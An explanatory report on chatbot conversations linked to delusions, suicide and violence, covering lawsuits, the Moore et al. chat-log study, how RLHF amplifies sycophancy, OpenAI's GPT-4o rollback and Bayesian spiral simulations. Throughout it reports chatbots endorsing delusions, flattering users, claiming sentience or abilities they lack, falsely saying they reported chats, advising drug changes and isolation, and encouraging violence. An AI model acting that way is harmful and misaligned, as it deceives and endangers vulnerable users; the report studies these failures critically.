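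If the allegation is accurate, the chatbot proposed the attack and assigned it to Jonathan. In the other violent cases, there is either no evidence that a chatbot proposed violence or only a relative's memory of one message. Jonathan hurt nobody. According to his father's suit, he went armed to a site near the airport and waited for a truck that never came. According to the headline on O'Brien's report, he resisted the call for mass casualties, but other accounts describe an attempted attack. The accounts differ on an important point, whether he refused to carry out the attack or prepared for it and found no target.

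Google has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Court Watch, the company wrote in its motion that Gemini had referred Jonathan to a crisis line several times, including in one of their last exchanges. Google also wrote that Gemini had once tried to end the conversation for his safety, and that Jonathan replied that it had misunderstood him. The father quotes a final message in which Gemini allegedly agreed with his son's decision to die. Both accounts could be true, as in Adam Raine's case. But the referrals would not rebut the claim about the airport, which concerns danger to other people. The judge had not ruled when Court Watch published its report, so the father's claims remain allegations supported by extracts from the chats.

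### Attacks that involved only information

Lists of chatbot-related deaths often include the explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the shooting at Florida State University that April, and a young man's killing of his mother in Prestatyn, Wales, that October. These attacks belong in a separate category because the reports describe chatbots supplying information, not reinforcing a belief. Police said the Las Vegas bomber used ChatGPT to look up explosives and firearms. The Florida suspect asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at the university and when the student union was busiest, according to The Nightly's *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect*. The Prestatyn killer asked DeepSeek's chatbot about weapons, and it first refused but answered when he gave a false reason. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in The Philadelphia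 Inquirer (2026) said ChatGPT gave the Florida suspect factual answers and did not encourage illegal activity. This is the company's own account, and the Florida case would need reclassifying if the full messages showed ChatGPT endorsing a grievance or a decision to attack.

### Eugene Torres and the simulation

Torres, the Manhattan accountant, injured nobody, but for about a week he followed ChatGPT's instructions on his drugs and relationships. He had first used it for spreadsheets and legal advice. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) recounts that in May 2025 he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up.

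According to the Times report quoted by the technology writer Gruber (2025), Torres came to believe that he could escape the false universe only by unplugging his mind from it. He asked ChatGPT how to do this and told it which drugs he was taking. It instructed him to give up his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine, and have "minimal interaction" with other people. He followed these instructions and cut ties with his friends and family.

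In the most dangerous exchange, Raw Story writes, ChatGPT encouraged Torres to jump from a building to prove that he could bend reality. By Gruber's description, Torres had asked whether he could fly if he truly believed it, so the idea was his, although a reply that confirmed it could have killed him.

Torres eventually suspected that ChatGPT was flattering him and told it to stop "gassing me up" and tell him the truth. It answered that he was supposed to break, and claimed that it had broken 12 other people and that he was the first to survive and demand reform. ChatGPT had no access to a record of other users it had harmed, so it must have made up the 12 people. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Times that the chatbot was still being sycophantic. Torres had asked for a hidden truth, and ChatGPT gave him one that again made him exceptional.

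So when Torres tried to check the story, he got another one in its place. ChatGPT urged him to expose it, and Gizmodo reported that the chatbot was telling users to alert the media. Torres contacted a Times reporter, which is how the case became public. When the Times published its article, he was still using ChatGPT and now believed that it was sentient and that he had to protect its morality.

Gruber objects that the Times opened by claiming that ChatGPT had distorted Torres's sense of reality but showed only that its replies fed his delusions. He points out that Torres raised the idea of a simulation himself, and argues that a man taking sleeping pills, anti-anxiety medicine and ketamine was probably already unwell. Torres and his mother say he had no history of an illness that might cause a break with reality, and many people take medicine for sleep or anxiety without becoming psychotic.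 The ketamine is better support for Gruber's argument, because it can make the world seem unreal. Gruber is right that the report does not establish what started the episode. But he accepts that ChatGPT's answers were bad, and those answers included the instructions about drugs and isolation, whatever Torres's health had been.

### Allan Brooks and the supposed discovery

Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 developing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. The Times reconstructed the episode from the transcript he gave its reporters. He began by asking for a simple explanation of pi after watching a video with his son. When he expressed some doubts about how mathematics describes the world, ChatGPT praised his insight. He then built a framework with the chatbot, which treated it as revolutionary.

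ChatGPT then told Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. If that was true, he had a duty to warn people. He contacted security specialists and government agencies, including the U.S. National Security Agency, and the chatbot drafted messages for him. It also suggested that he describe himself on LinkedIn as an independent security researcher. Hardly anyone replied to the warnings.

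Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, by the newspaper's count. Early on he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, and it assured him that he did not. He kept asking in the same conversation, with the chatbot's earlier praise still in the context window. ChatGPT had no independent way to test the theory, but he took its repeated agreement as confirmation.

The episode ended when Brooks described the discovery to Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Gemini assessed only a summary, without the three weeks of praise that had come before. Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which eventually admitted that the theory was not what it had claimed. Even then, ChatGPT claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no means of doing, according to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who analysed the transcript.

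Brooks had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but she relied only on the text and did not treat him. He later brought one of the seven lawsuits filed in California courts in November 2025. His case has a nearly complete chat log and a clear outside check on the belief, but no clinical examination from the time.

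### Thongbue Wongbandue's journey

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, died on 28 March 2025 after a fall. He had been hurrying to catch a train to New York, where he expected to meet a woman called "Big sis Billie". Billie was a chatbot persona that Meta offered on its messaging service. His family gave the chats to Reuters, which published the story that August.

The persona told him repeatedly that it was real. According to Reuters, it also raised the idea of meeting in person by asking whether it should come to see him. He offered to travel instead, and it gave him a street address in New York. The full exchange was about a thousand words long, a tiny fraction of what Brooks and ChatGPT wrote.

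Wongbandue had suffered a stroke years earlier and had begun to have episodes of confusion in early 2025. On the day of the trip, his family tried to talk him out of going but failed. It is doubtful that his belief was a delusion in the psychiatric sense, because the persona had falsely told him it was real when he asked, and a healthier person might have believed it for a while too. Confusion might also have led him to make a risky journey for some other reason, but the chat log shows that this one depended on the persona's claim to be a real woman with a home he could visit.

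### Two decisions about health

A 60-year-old man who had been using bromide in place of table salt arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had decided on his own to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the harms of salt, and he told his doctors that he got the idea of a substitute from ChatGPT. He recovered with treatment, and his physicians published the case in 2025. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it named bromide as a possible replacement and gave no specific health warning. Their report documents his illness well, but it is poor evidence of what the chatbot told him because they never saw his conversation.

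Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Chinese citizen living in Seattle, died of an epileptic seizure in February 2026 after months of heavy use of GPT-4o. She had told ChatGPT that her medication seemed to slow her thinking and asked about reducing it. According to the chat records her parents cite, the chatbot encouraged her and drew up a plan, and she ended up taking no medication. Her doctors had not prescribed the change. Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026.

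Wan herself brought up the idea of reducing her medicine, and her complaint about it may well have been accurate. Nothing in the public account suggests she was delusional. Her parents allege that ChatGPT strengthened her intention, when a doctor could have examined it and perhaps offered a safer treatment. Her case is closer to Torres's drug changes than to the bromide poisoning, although Torres acted on a false belief about the world, while Wan was responding to a side effect she thought she had noticed. No court has yet tested her parents' account or decided whether the change in medication caused the seizure.

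## What do the chat logs of affected users contain?

In most of the suicide and violence cases, the public has seen only selected extracts from the chats. Complete logs also include what the chatbot wrote on ordinary days. Moore, Mehta and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages between 19 people and their chatbots in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and later in the proceedings of FAccT, a computing conference.

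### The users and the method

The team, led by Jared Moore at Stanford, found participants through a survey and a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them. Journalists referred others whose stories they had investigated. One of the 19 participants had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, so someone else must have supplied that log. Some participants had already been in the news, so the study does not independently confirm the press cases.

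The logs contain 4,761 conversations and vary widely in size. The largest has 121,415 messages in 984 conversations over 583 days. The smallest is a single conversation of 125 messages, and four other participants also supplied only one conversation. The three largest logs account for 57% of all messages. To keep them from dominating the results, the researchers calculated a rate for each participant and averaged the 19 rates. The paper's main percentages are averages of this kind, although it often describes them as shares of all user or chatbot messages.

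The team, which included a psychiatrist, wrote 28 codes, which are yes-or-no labels for messages. For example, if a user wrote that he had built a machine that sees the future, his message would match the code for delusional thinking. If the chatbot called the machine the discovery of the century, its reply would match two codes, one for endorsing a delusion and one for ascribing grand significance to the user or his ideas.

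Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, did most of the labelling because 391,562 messages were too many for a team to read closely. It scored how well each code fitted each message on a scale from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a match, but codes about harm and a few others required at least 9.

The researchers then checked 560 of these labels by having three people judge each message. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566 for the model and 0.613 among the human raters, so people also found many messages hard to classify.

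The model mostly erred by flagging too many messages. It missed only 8 of the 191 matches that the human majority found, but it flagged 116 messages that the majority rejected. Half of the 560 messages were ones the model had already flagged, and the researchers drew the other half at random. In the random half, the model found 49 matches and the human majority found 25. The published rates are therefore probably too high, and for some codes much too high.

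### What the users believed

Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Six involved rituals, including texts that users pasted into new chats to preserve a persona. Four users thought they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. One log could contain several of these themes. One user believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another misunderstood the chatbot's incorrect explanation of physics, concluded that it was possible to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies.

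Sentience is also the most common theme in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a larger collection of 185 survey reports, 95 from users and 90 from partners, relatives and others who knew them. Of the 102 reports that described delusions, 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Only 16 involved a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery, a much smaller share than in Moore's logs. People who believe they have made a discovery, as Allan Brooks did, may therefore be more likely than others to come forward with full transcripts. Only 42 of the 185 reports mentioned intensive use, fewer than the logs would suggest, although respondents may not have thought to describe it.

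Chat logs don't show what users were thinking between messages or what happened at home. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) addresses this through 60- to 90-minute interviews with nine people from an online community of affected users. Many of Moore's participants also took part in the interview project, so the two studies describe some of the same episodes.

The interviewees often began by using the chatbot for practical or creative work. Over time they turned to it for emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration, usually on a technical project or an expansive theory. Its praise sometimes led them to treat it as an "intellectual authority". Several came to think it was alive or an emerging consciousness, and some formed romantic attachments they had not sought. Some publicised their work, contacted outsiders or tried to obtain patents. They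 also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

These accounts follow a similar course to the Brooks and Torres cases, which also began with ordinary questions. But when interviewed, the users had already decided that the experience was harmful, and they belonged to a community where people compare such stories. That could make their memories more alike than the original events were. The interviews are better evidence of the consequences in daily life than of the order in which a belief developed, which the logs record more reliably.

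### What the chatbots wrote

The table gives the average rates for eight of the 28 codes. The last column shows how many of the model's matches most human reviewers agreed with when the researchers checked that code.

| Content of the message | Average rate | Matches upheld by people |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| User implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% of user messages | 7 of 12 |
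| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% of chatbot messages | 11 of 12 |

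The sentience figure is the most trustworthy of the main results. People upheld nearly all the matches they checked, and 18 of the 19 logs contained at least five such messages. The figure for grand significance is much less reliable, because people rejected nine of the 13 matches and often disagreed about what counted as "grand". The last column is only a rough guide to the error because people checked so few messages per code, but it is a good reason not to treat the 37.5% as exact.

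The chatbots endorsed delusions in a larger share of their messages than the users did. Message length could contribute to this difference, because a long reply gives the labelling model more text in which to find a match than a short question does. A chatbot that repeated and elaborated on every claim could have the higher rate even if the user had introduced all the ideas, so the difference does not establish that the chatbots were leading the users further into delusion.

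Moore's team counted five kinds of chatbot response as sycophancy: affirmation, claims of grand significance, summaries of what the user had just said, claims that others admired the user, and dismissal of evidence against the user's idea. The preprint gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as above 70% in one place and above 80% in another. The researchers' summary of the published paper gives the lower figure.

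This definition of sycophancy is broad. It includes summarising what someone has said, which can be a good way to check understanding, and encouragement, which is often deserved. The chatbots dismissed counterevidence in just 2.7% of their messages, but they could do so only when someone had raised some. One user raised counterevidence from articles and acquaintances in a conversation about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that he or she was in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress.

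**The Brooks transcript.** Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, did a similar analysis of all of Brooks's chats with ChatGPT, which ran to more than a million words, and published the results in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He used automatic text-labelling programs, called classifiers, that OpenAI had developed and released as part of research with MIT. They labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming the user's "uniqueness", Futurism reported.

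These percentages are higher than most of those in Moore's study, but the two sets can't be compared directly because the labels and programs differ. Adler also picked a conversation that he already knew had gone badly. His stronger point is that OpenAI had tools that could have flagged the conversation while it was happening. Their usefulness as an alarm depends on how often they flag harmless conversations. A reviewer would learn little from a high score if the tools also found "unwavering agreement" in most friendly chats about cooking.

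Adler also found that ChatGPT had repeated its false claim about reporting the conversation to OpenAI. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler began to doubt his own expertise as he read the exchange. Brooks had no inside knowledge of the company to help him judge the claim. Moore's code for misrepresented abilities covers such claims, as well as promises that a chatbot cannot keep and descriptions of physical acts.

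### What followed a declaration of love

All 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or a close platonic bond with it. The paper gives the number who expressed romantic interest as 19 in one place and 15 in another, probably because it used different thresholds. All 19 sent at least one such message, and 15 sent at least five. The labelling model could easily be wrong about a single message, so 15 is the safer number.

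Moore's team also checked, for each user message that expressed romantic interest, whether the chatbot expressed romantic interest at least once in the next three messages. They compared how often this happened with a baseline, the chance of finding a romantic chatbot message among any three messages in the logs. If *p* is the share of all messages in which the chatbot expresses romantic interest, and each message is independent of the others, the baseline is 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

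After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about two and a half times as likely to do the same, and about twice as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These estimates come from figures of 7.4 and 3.9 reported by Moore and colleagues. Their text describes the figures as "times as likely", but their chart caption describes them as odds ratios, and neither can be a ratio of probabilities. The labelling model marked 45,086 chatbot messages as romantic, or 11.5% of all messages, so the formula gives a baseline probability of about 31%, and 7.4 times that is more than 100%. A probability of 31% means odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 7.4 gives about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of roughly 77%. The estimate for sentience comes from the same calculation.

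That is still a large difference, but it does not show that the user's message prompted the reply. Romantic messages were concentrated in certain logs. A user planning a wedding with a character will send and receive many of them, while the baseline also includes people who discussed physics, so the ratio would be high even if the chatbot had started every romance. In one log, the chatbot does seem to have started it. A user working on a screenplay fell in love with the chatbot after it wrote love letters in the voice of a character. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a companion study, uses a statistical model to separate the user's influence on the chatbot from the chatbot's influence on the user.

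After a romantic message, conversations tended to continue for longer, but users were less likely than usual to express a delusion in the next three messages. The researchers noticed two groups of users, those who made supposed discoveries with a chatbot they treated as a research partner and those who had a love affair with it.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Moore's team checked messages about suicide and violence more carefully, with two researchers reading every user message that the model had flagged for either. They kept 69 of 81 messages as real expressions of suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, and 82 of 133 as real expressions of violent thoughts about others. The next table shows the percentage of these messages for which each kind of chatbot reply appeared at least once in the three messages that followed. The percentages don't add up to 100 because a chatbot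 could both acknowledge the user's feelings and discourage the act.

| Chatbot's reply | After 69 suicidal messages | After 82 violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings behind the thought | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4%, including referrals to help | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about seven of the 69 suicidal messages, and violence after about 27 of the 82 violent ones. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot accepted both the delusion and the grievance, and suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

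According to one sentence in the preprint, the chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases, but the chart beside it shows 33.3%. The summary of the published version gives 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement, so the 17% is almost certainly the discouragement rate copied into the wrong sentence.

The alarming rate of one third comes from very few people. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, and three sent five or more suicidal ones. A single long conversation in which the chatbot took the user's side could account for much of the encouragement. The difference between suicide and violence might then reflect who happened to be in the sample, so it doesn't show that chatbots in general are three times as likely to encourage violence as suicide.

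The labels on the replies are also less certain than those on the users' messages, because nobody checked all of them by hand. When people reviewed ten messages that the labelling model had flagged as facilitating violence, they agreed with only three. They also agreed with three of ten for self-harm. They rejected one match that described a deadly device with safety locks and another about resurrecting the dead. The test drew its examples from the whole logs, where real encouragement is rare and so a larger share of matches are false alarms. A match that directly follows a real threat is more likely to be correct. Even so, the true rate of encouragement could be well below a third, and the true rate of discouragement could be below 16.7%, because the discouragement label had the same problem.

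### What is missing from the logs

The study has no comparison group. Every log comes from someone whose chatbot use went badly, so the rates do not show how harmful conversations differ from harmless ones. If the same chatbots affirmed most users in 65% of their messages, that figure would reflect the chatbots' usual behavior and explain little about why these 19 people were harmed. A useful comparison would apply the same codes to the logs of people who used the same models as heavily over the same months without coming to harm. Moore's team acknowledges this limit and warns against using the codes to decide whether a given conversation is delusional.

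The participants also selected themselves. Someone who still believes his chatbot is conscious has no reason to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and someone too ill or embarrassed to share the logs would also be missing. This could bias the results in either direction. Volunteers may have had unusually dramatic conversations, but most had recovered enough to see that something had gone wrong. The researchers had no official diagnoses, so "delusional" in their study describes the text of a message. Messages written as satire, or to test how far the chatbot would go, could receive some of the same labels.

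Of the chats, 81% were with GPT-4o and 11.8% were with GPT-5. The researchers also found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats, but did not have enough data to say whether the two models differed. Chat logs from companion chatbots, which featured in several of the earliest cases, remain almost unstudied.

Even for GPT-4o, a log preserves only the reply the user happened to receive. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took excerpts from 18 of the same users' logs and had GPT-4o answer the users' messages again. By its measure, delusional behaviour appeared in 50.3% of the new replies, compared with 86.2% of the original ones. Some of this drop was inevitable because the researchers had chosen excerpts with harmful original replies, and about a third of those replies came from other or unidentified models. But the drop also means that a user with the same history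 could have received a more sensible answer on another attempt.

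## Why do chatbots agree with false beliefs, and can agreement alone produce certainty?

Chatbots agree with false beliefs partly because companies train them on people's reactions to their replies, and people tend to like agreement. It is harder to establish whether agreement alone can make a user certain of something false. Mathematical models suggest that it can, even if the user reasons well, but they leave out friends, doctors and most of the other influences on what a person believes.

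### How training rewards agreement

A language model that has only learned to continue text does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Companies therefore train it further, usually with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person chooses the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each reply a score that predicts what people will prefer.
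3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to write replies with high scores.

This process can reward agreement even if nobody asks for it. Suppose a user writes that a colleague insulted her in an email, and raters compare a reply that tells her she is right to be hurt with one that suggests the colleague was in a hurry. If they choose the sympathetic reply slightly more often, similar replies will score higher, including replies to people whose suspicions are false. Users may notice the problem only later. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT about a conflict at work. ChatGPT called the user's feelings justified and praised their bravery, but the user later decided they had imagined most of the conflict.

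A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains the mathematics. In a common type of reward model, if people choose reply A over reply B with probability *p*, A's score exceeds B's by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Ideal training then multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's score and β is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

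For example, suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief in 20% of its replies, and raters prefer agreement to correction by 55 to 45. The gap in scores is about 0.2. If β is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, raising the rate to 65%. If the model had started at 0.1%, the same training would have raised the rate to only 0.7%. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula. Training therefore probably has little effect on replies about the capital of France, and more on replies about a user's unpublished theory or spiritual experience, which are likely to vary more before training.

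Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models on quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they compared 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more replies, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. At least for trivia, the reward models usually gave corrections the higher score.

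Researchers differ on how strongly people prefer agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an early source of the training explanation, reports that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, although they also favoured truthful replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker effect in three collections of human ratings. In the collection with the largest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. In the collection with the smallest effect, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. The researchers did this work at Meta, which makes chatbots.

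Training may still explain why chatbots agree with false beliefs even though raters' average preference for agreement is weak, because training can amplify a weak preference. The preference also varies widely between datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, agreeable replies had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies to their own messages, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection of ratings from five countries. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because people like answers that match their own beliefs. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture but doesn't confirm it, since the two datasets differ in other ways.

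Companies use language models to score replies against written criteria, and those criteria can also encourage agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a program trained to continue text may also favour examples that fit the story the user has begun.

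### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described a failure of this kind after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. It had begun releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

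OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail. The company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

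A thumbs-up usually comes from the person who wrote the message, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to be the most biased. It also records how a reply feels at the time, before the user has acted on it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said this was apparently the first time the company had added such a signal, and thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky.

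OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but people may well like a model that flatters them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The update also cannot explain the best-known cases. Adam Raine died nearly two weeks before it, and Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks had their long conversations in May, after OpenAI restored the earlier version. That version was still sycophantic enough to treat Brooks's theory as revolutionary.

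### A model of a user who reasons well

One might expect agreement to mislead only careless or gullible people. To test this, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. In their example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the true answer is that they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

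1. The user states a view, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 30% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of data, such as two of the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of data. With probability π, it reports whatever most strengthens the view she has just stated, even if that means inventing it. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully.
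4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply is honest.

The chatbot's sycophancy rate, π, ranges from 0 (every reply is impartial) to 1 (every reply is sycophantic). The chatbot does not steer the user towards either answer in the long run. The researchers count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user's confidence in the false answer reaches 99% within 100 rounds.

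The calculation is easiest with odds. A headline that points to danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies the odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. A headline that points to safety divides those odds by 1.5. One reply of each kind leaves the odds unchanged, so the overall change depends only on how many more replies confirm the false belief than contradict it.

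A user who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and the 99% threshold is odds of 99 to 1. Each confirming reply beyond the number of disconfirming ones multiplies her odds by 1.5. She needs a surplus of 12 to pass the threshold, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. A user who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so her odds must grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, which takes a surplus of 23.

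| Surplus of confirming replies | Belief of a user who starts at 50% | Belief of a user who starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 4.9% |
| 8 | 96.2% | 20.6% |
| 12 | 99.2% | 56.7% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 86.9% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 97.1% |
| 23 | 99.99% | 99.1% |

Each reply is weak evidence, but a user who starts out 50% confident in a false belief would pass the threshold if 56 of 100 replies supported the belief and 44 contradicted it.

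### What happened in the simulations

Chandra and colleagues raised π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. Every user started at 50%. Spirals were rare at π = 0, because long runs of misleading data are rare when the chatbot is impartial. Under the model's rules, the chance of ever reaching a surplus of 12 with such a chatbot is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. The rate of spirals was significantly higher even at π = 0.1 and kept rising with π, reaching half of all conversations at π = 1. At that setting, the replies contained no information about vaccines, so users were equally likely to become sure of either answer.

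The effect builds on itself because the user's belief determines what she says, and the chatbot confirms what she says. Suppose π is 0.5. When she is 50% confident in the false belief, 45% of the replies support it, so on balance the conversation still leads her towards the truth. At 60% confidence, the replies are evenly split. At 80%, 60% of them support the false belief, so the conversation tends to push her further towards it. A single misleading reply is enough to take her from 50% to the tipping point at 60%.

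The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented data at random, regardless of the user's view. It caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every π above 0. False information therefore explains only part of the result, and the rest comes from the chatbot matching its replies to the user's opinions.

How often real chatbots behave this way is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement that puts π at 50–70% for leading models. But Batista and Griffiths, citing the same work, report that the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, so the range may be too high for false beliefs. The programmer Simon Willison quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those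 about spirituality. These are shares of conversations rather than replies, so they can't be used as estimates of π. Rates are much higher in the logs of affected users, though on a broad definition of sycophancy.

### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

A company might try to prevent spirals by stopping its chatbot from inventing things. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that could report only true data but still chose the data that best suited the user. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with π and were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1.

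The arithmetic explains both results. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, both headlines point to safety 36% of the time, and the truthful chatbot has to report something that contradicts her. In the other 64% of its sycophantic replies, it reports a headline that supports her. An impartial chatbot's replies support her view 40% of the time, while a chatbot that invents data can always support it. A true report of one severe allergic reaction can mislead her if the chatbot never mentions how many people had only a sore arm.

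Another remedy is to warn users. The researchers told the simulated user exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often this one did so. She had to estimate that rate, π, during the conversation. If the replies kept echoing her own views, she concluded that the chatbot was unreliable and gave its replies less weight. Spirals became much rarer. With a very sycophantic chatbot, she typically remained unsure whether vaccines were safe rather than becoming convinced that they were dangerous.

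The warning worked less well against a moderately sycophantic chatbot. The rate of spirals stayed significantly above the impartial level when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and declined from 0.6 upwards. If many replies are honest, the user has good reason to keep listening, but she cannot tell which replies are honest. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge who knows that a prosecutor is selecting the evidence. The prosecutor can still raise the conviction rate because the evidence remains informative.

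Combining the two remedies didn't end the effect either. A truthful chatbot misled forewarned users more often than one that invented data, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot only selects facts. Real people may benefit less from a warning than the simulated user does. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them, and both continued to spiral. In other studies the researchers cite, some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it.

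### How far the model resembles a real conversation

The model has only one yes-or-no question, whereas real delusions often grow. Brooks went from asking about pi to believing he had a duty to warn governments, and ChatGPT supplied some of the steps. The simulated chatbot never proposes a new idea, so the model cannot show how a modest false belief turns into an extraordinary one.

The simulation also favors the false belief by starting the user at even odds. Few people begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that they can break the world's encryption. If the simulated user starts at 1%, she has only a 1% chance of stating the false view in the first round, and a sycophantic chatbot will otherwise confirm the true one. She would almost never collect the 23 extra confirmations she needs. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals less common.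 Real users, however, may keep writing about an idea they barely believe because it excites or frightens them, and a chatbot that agrees with whatever they write would confirm it each time.

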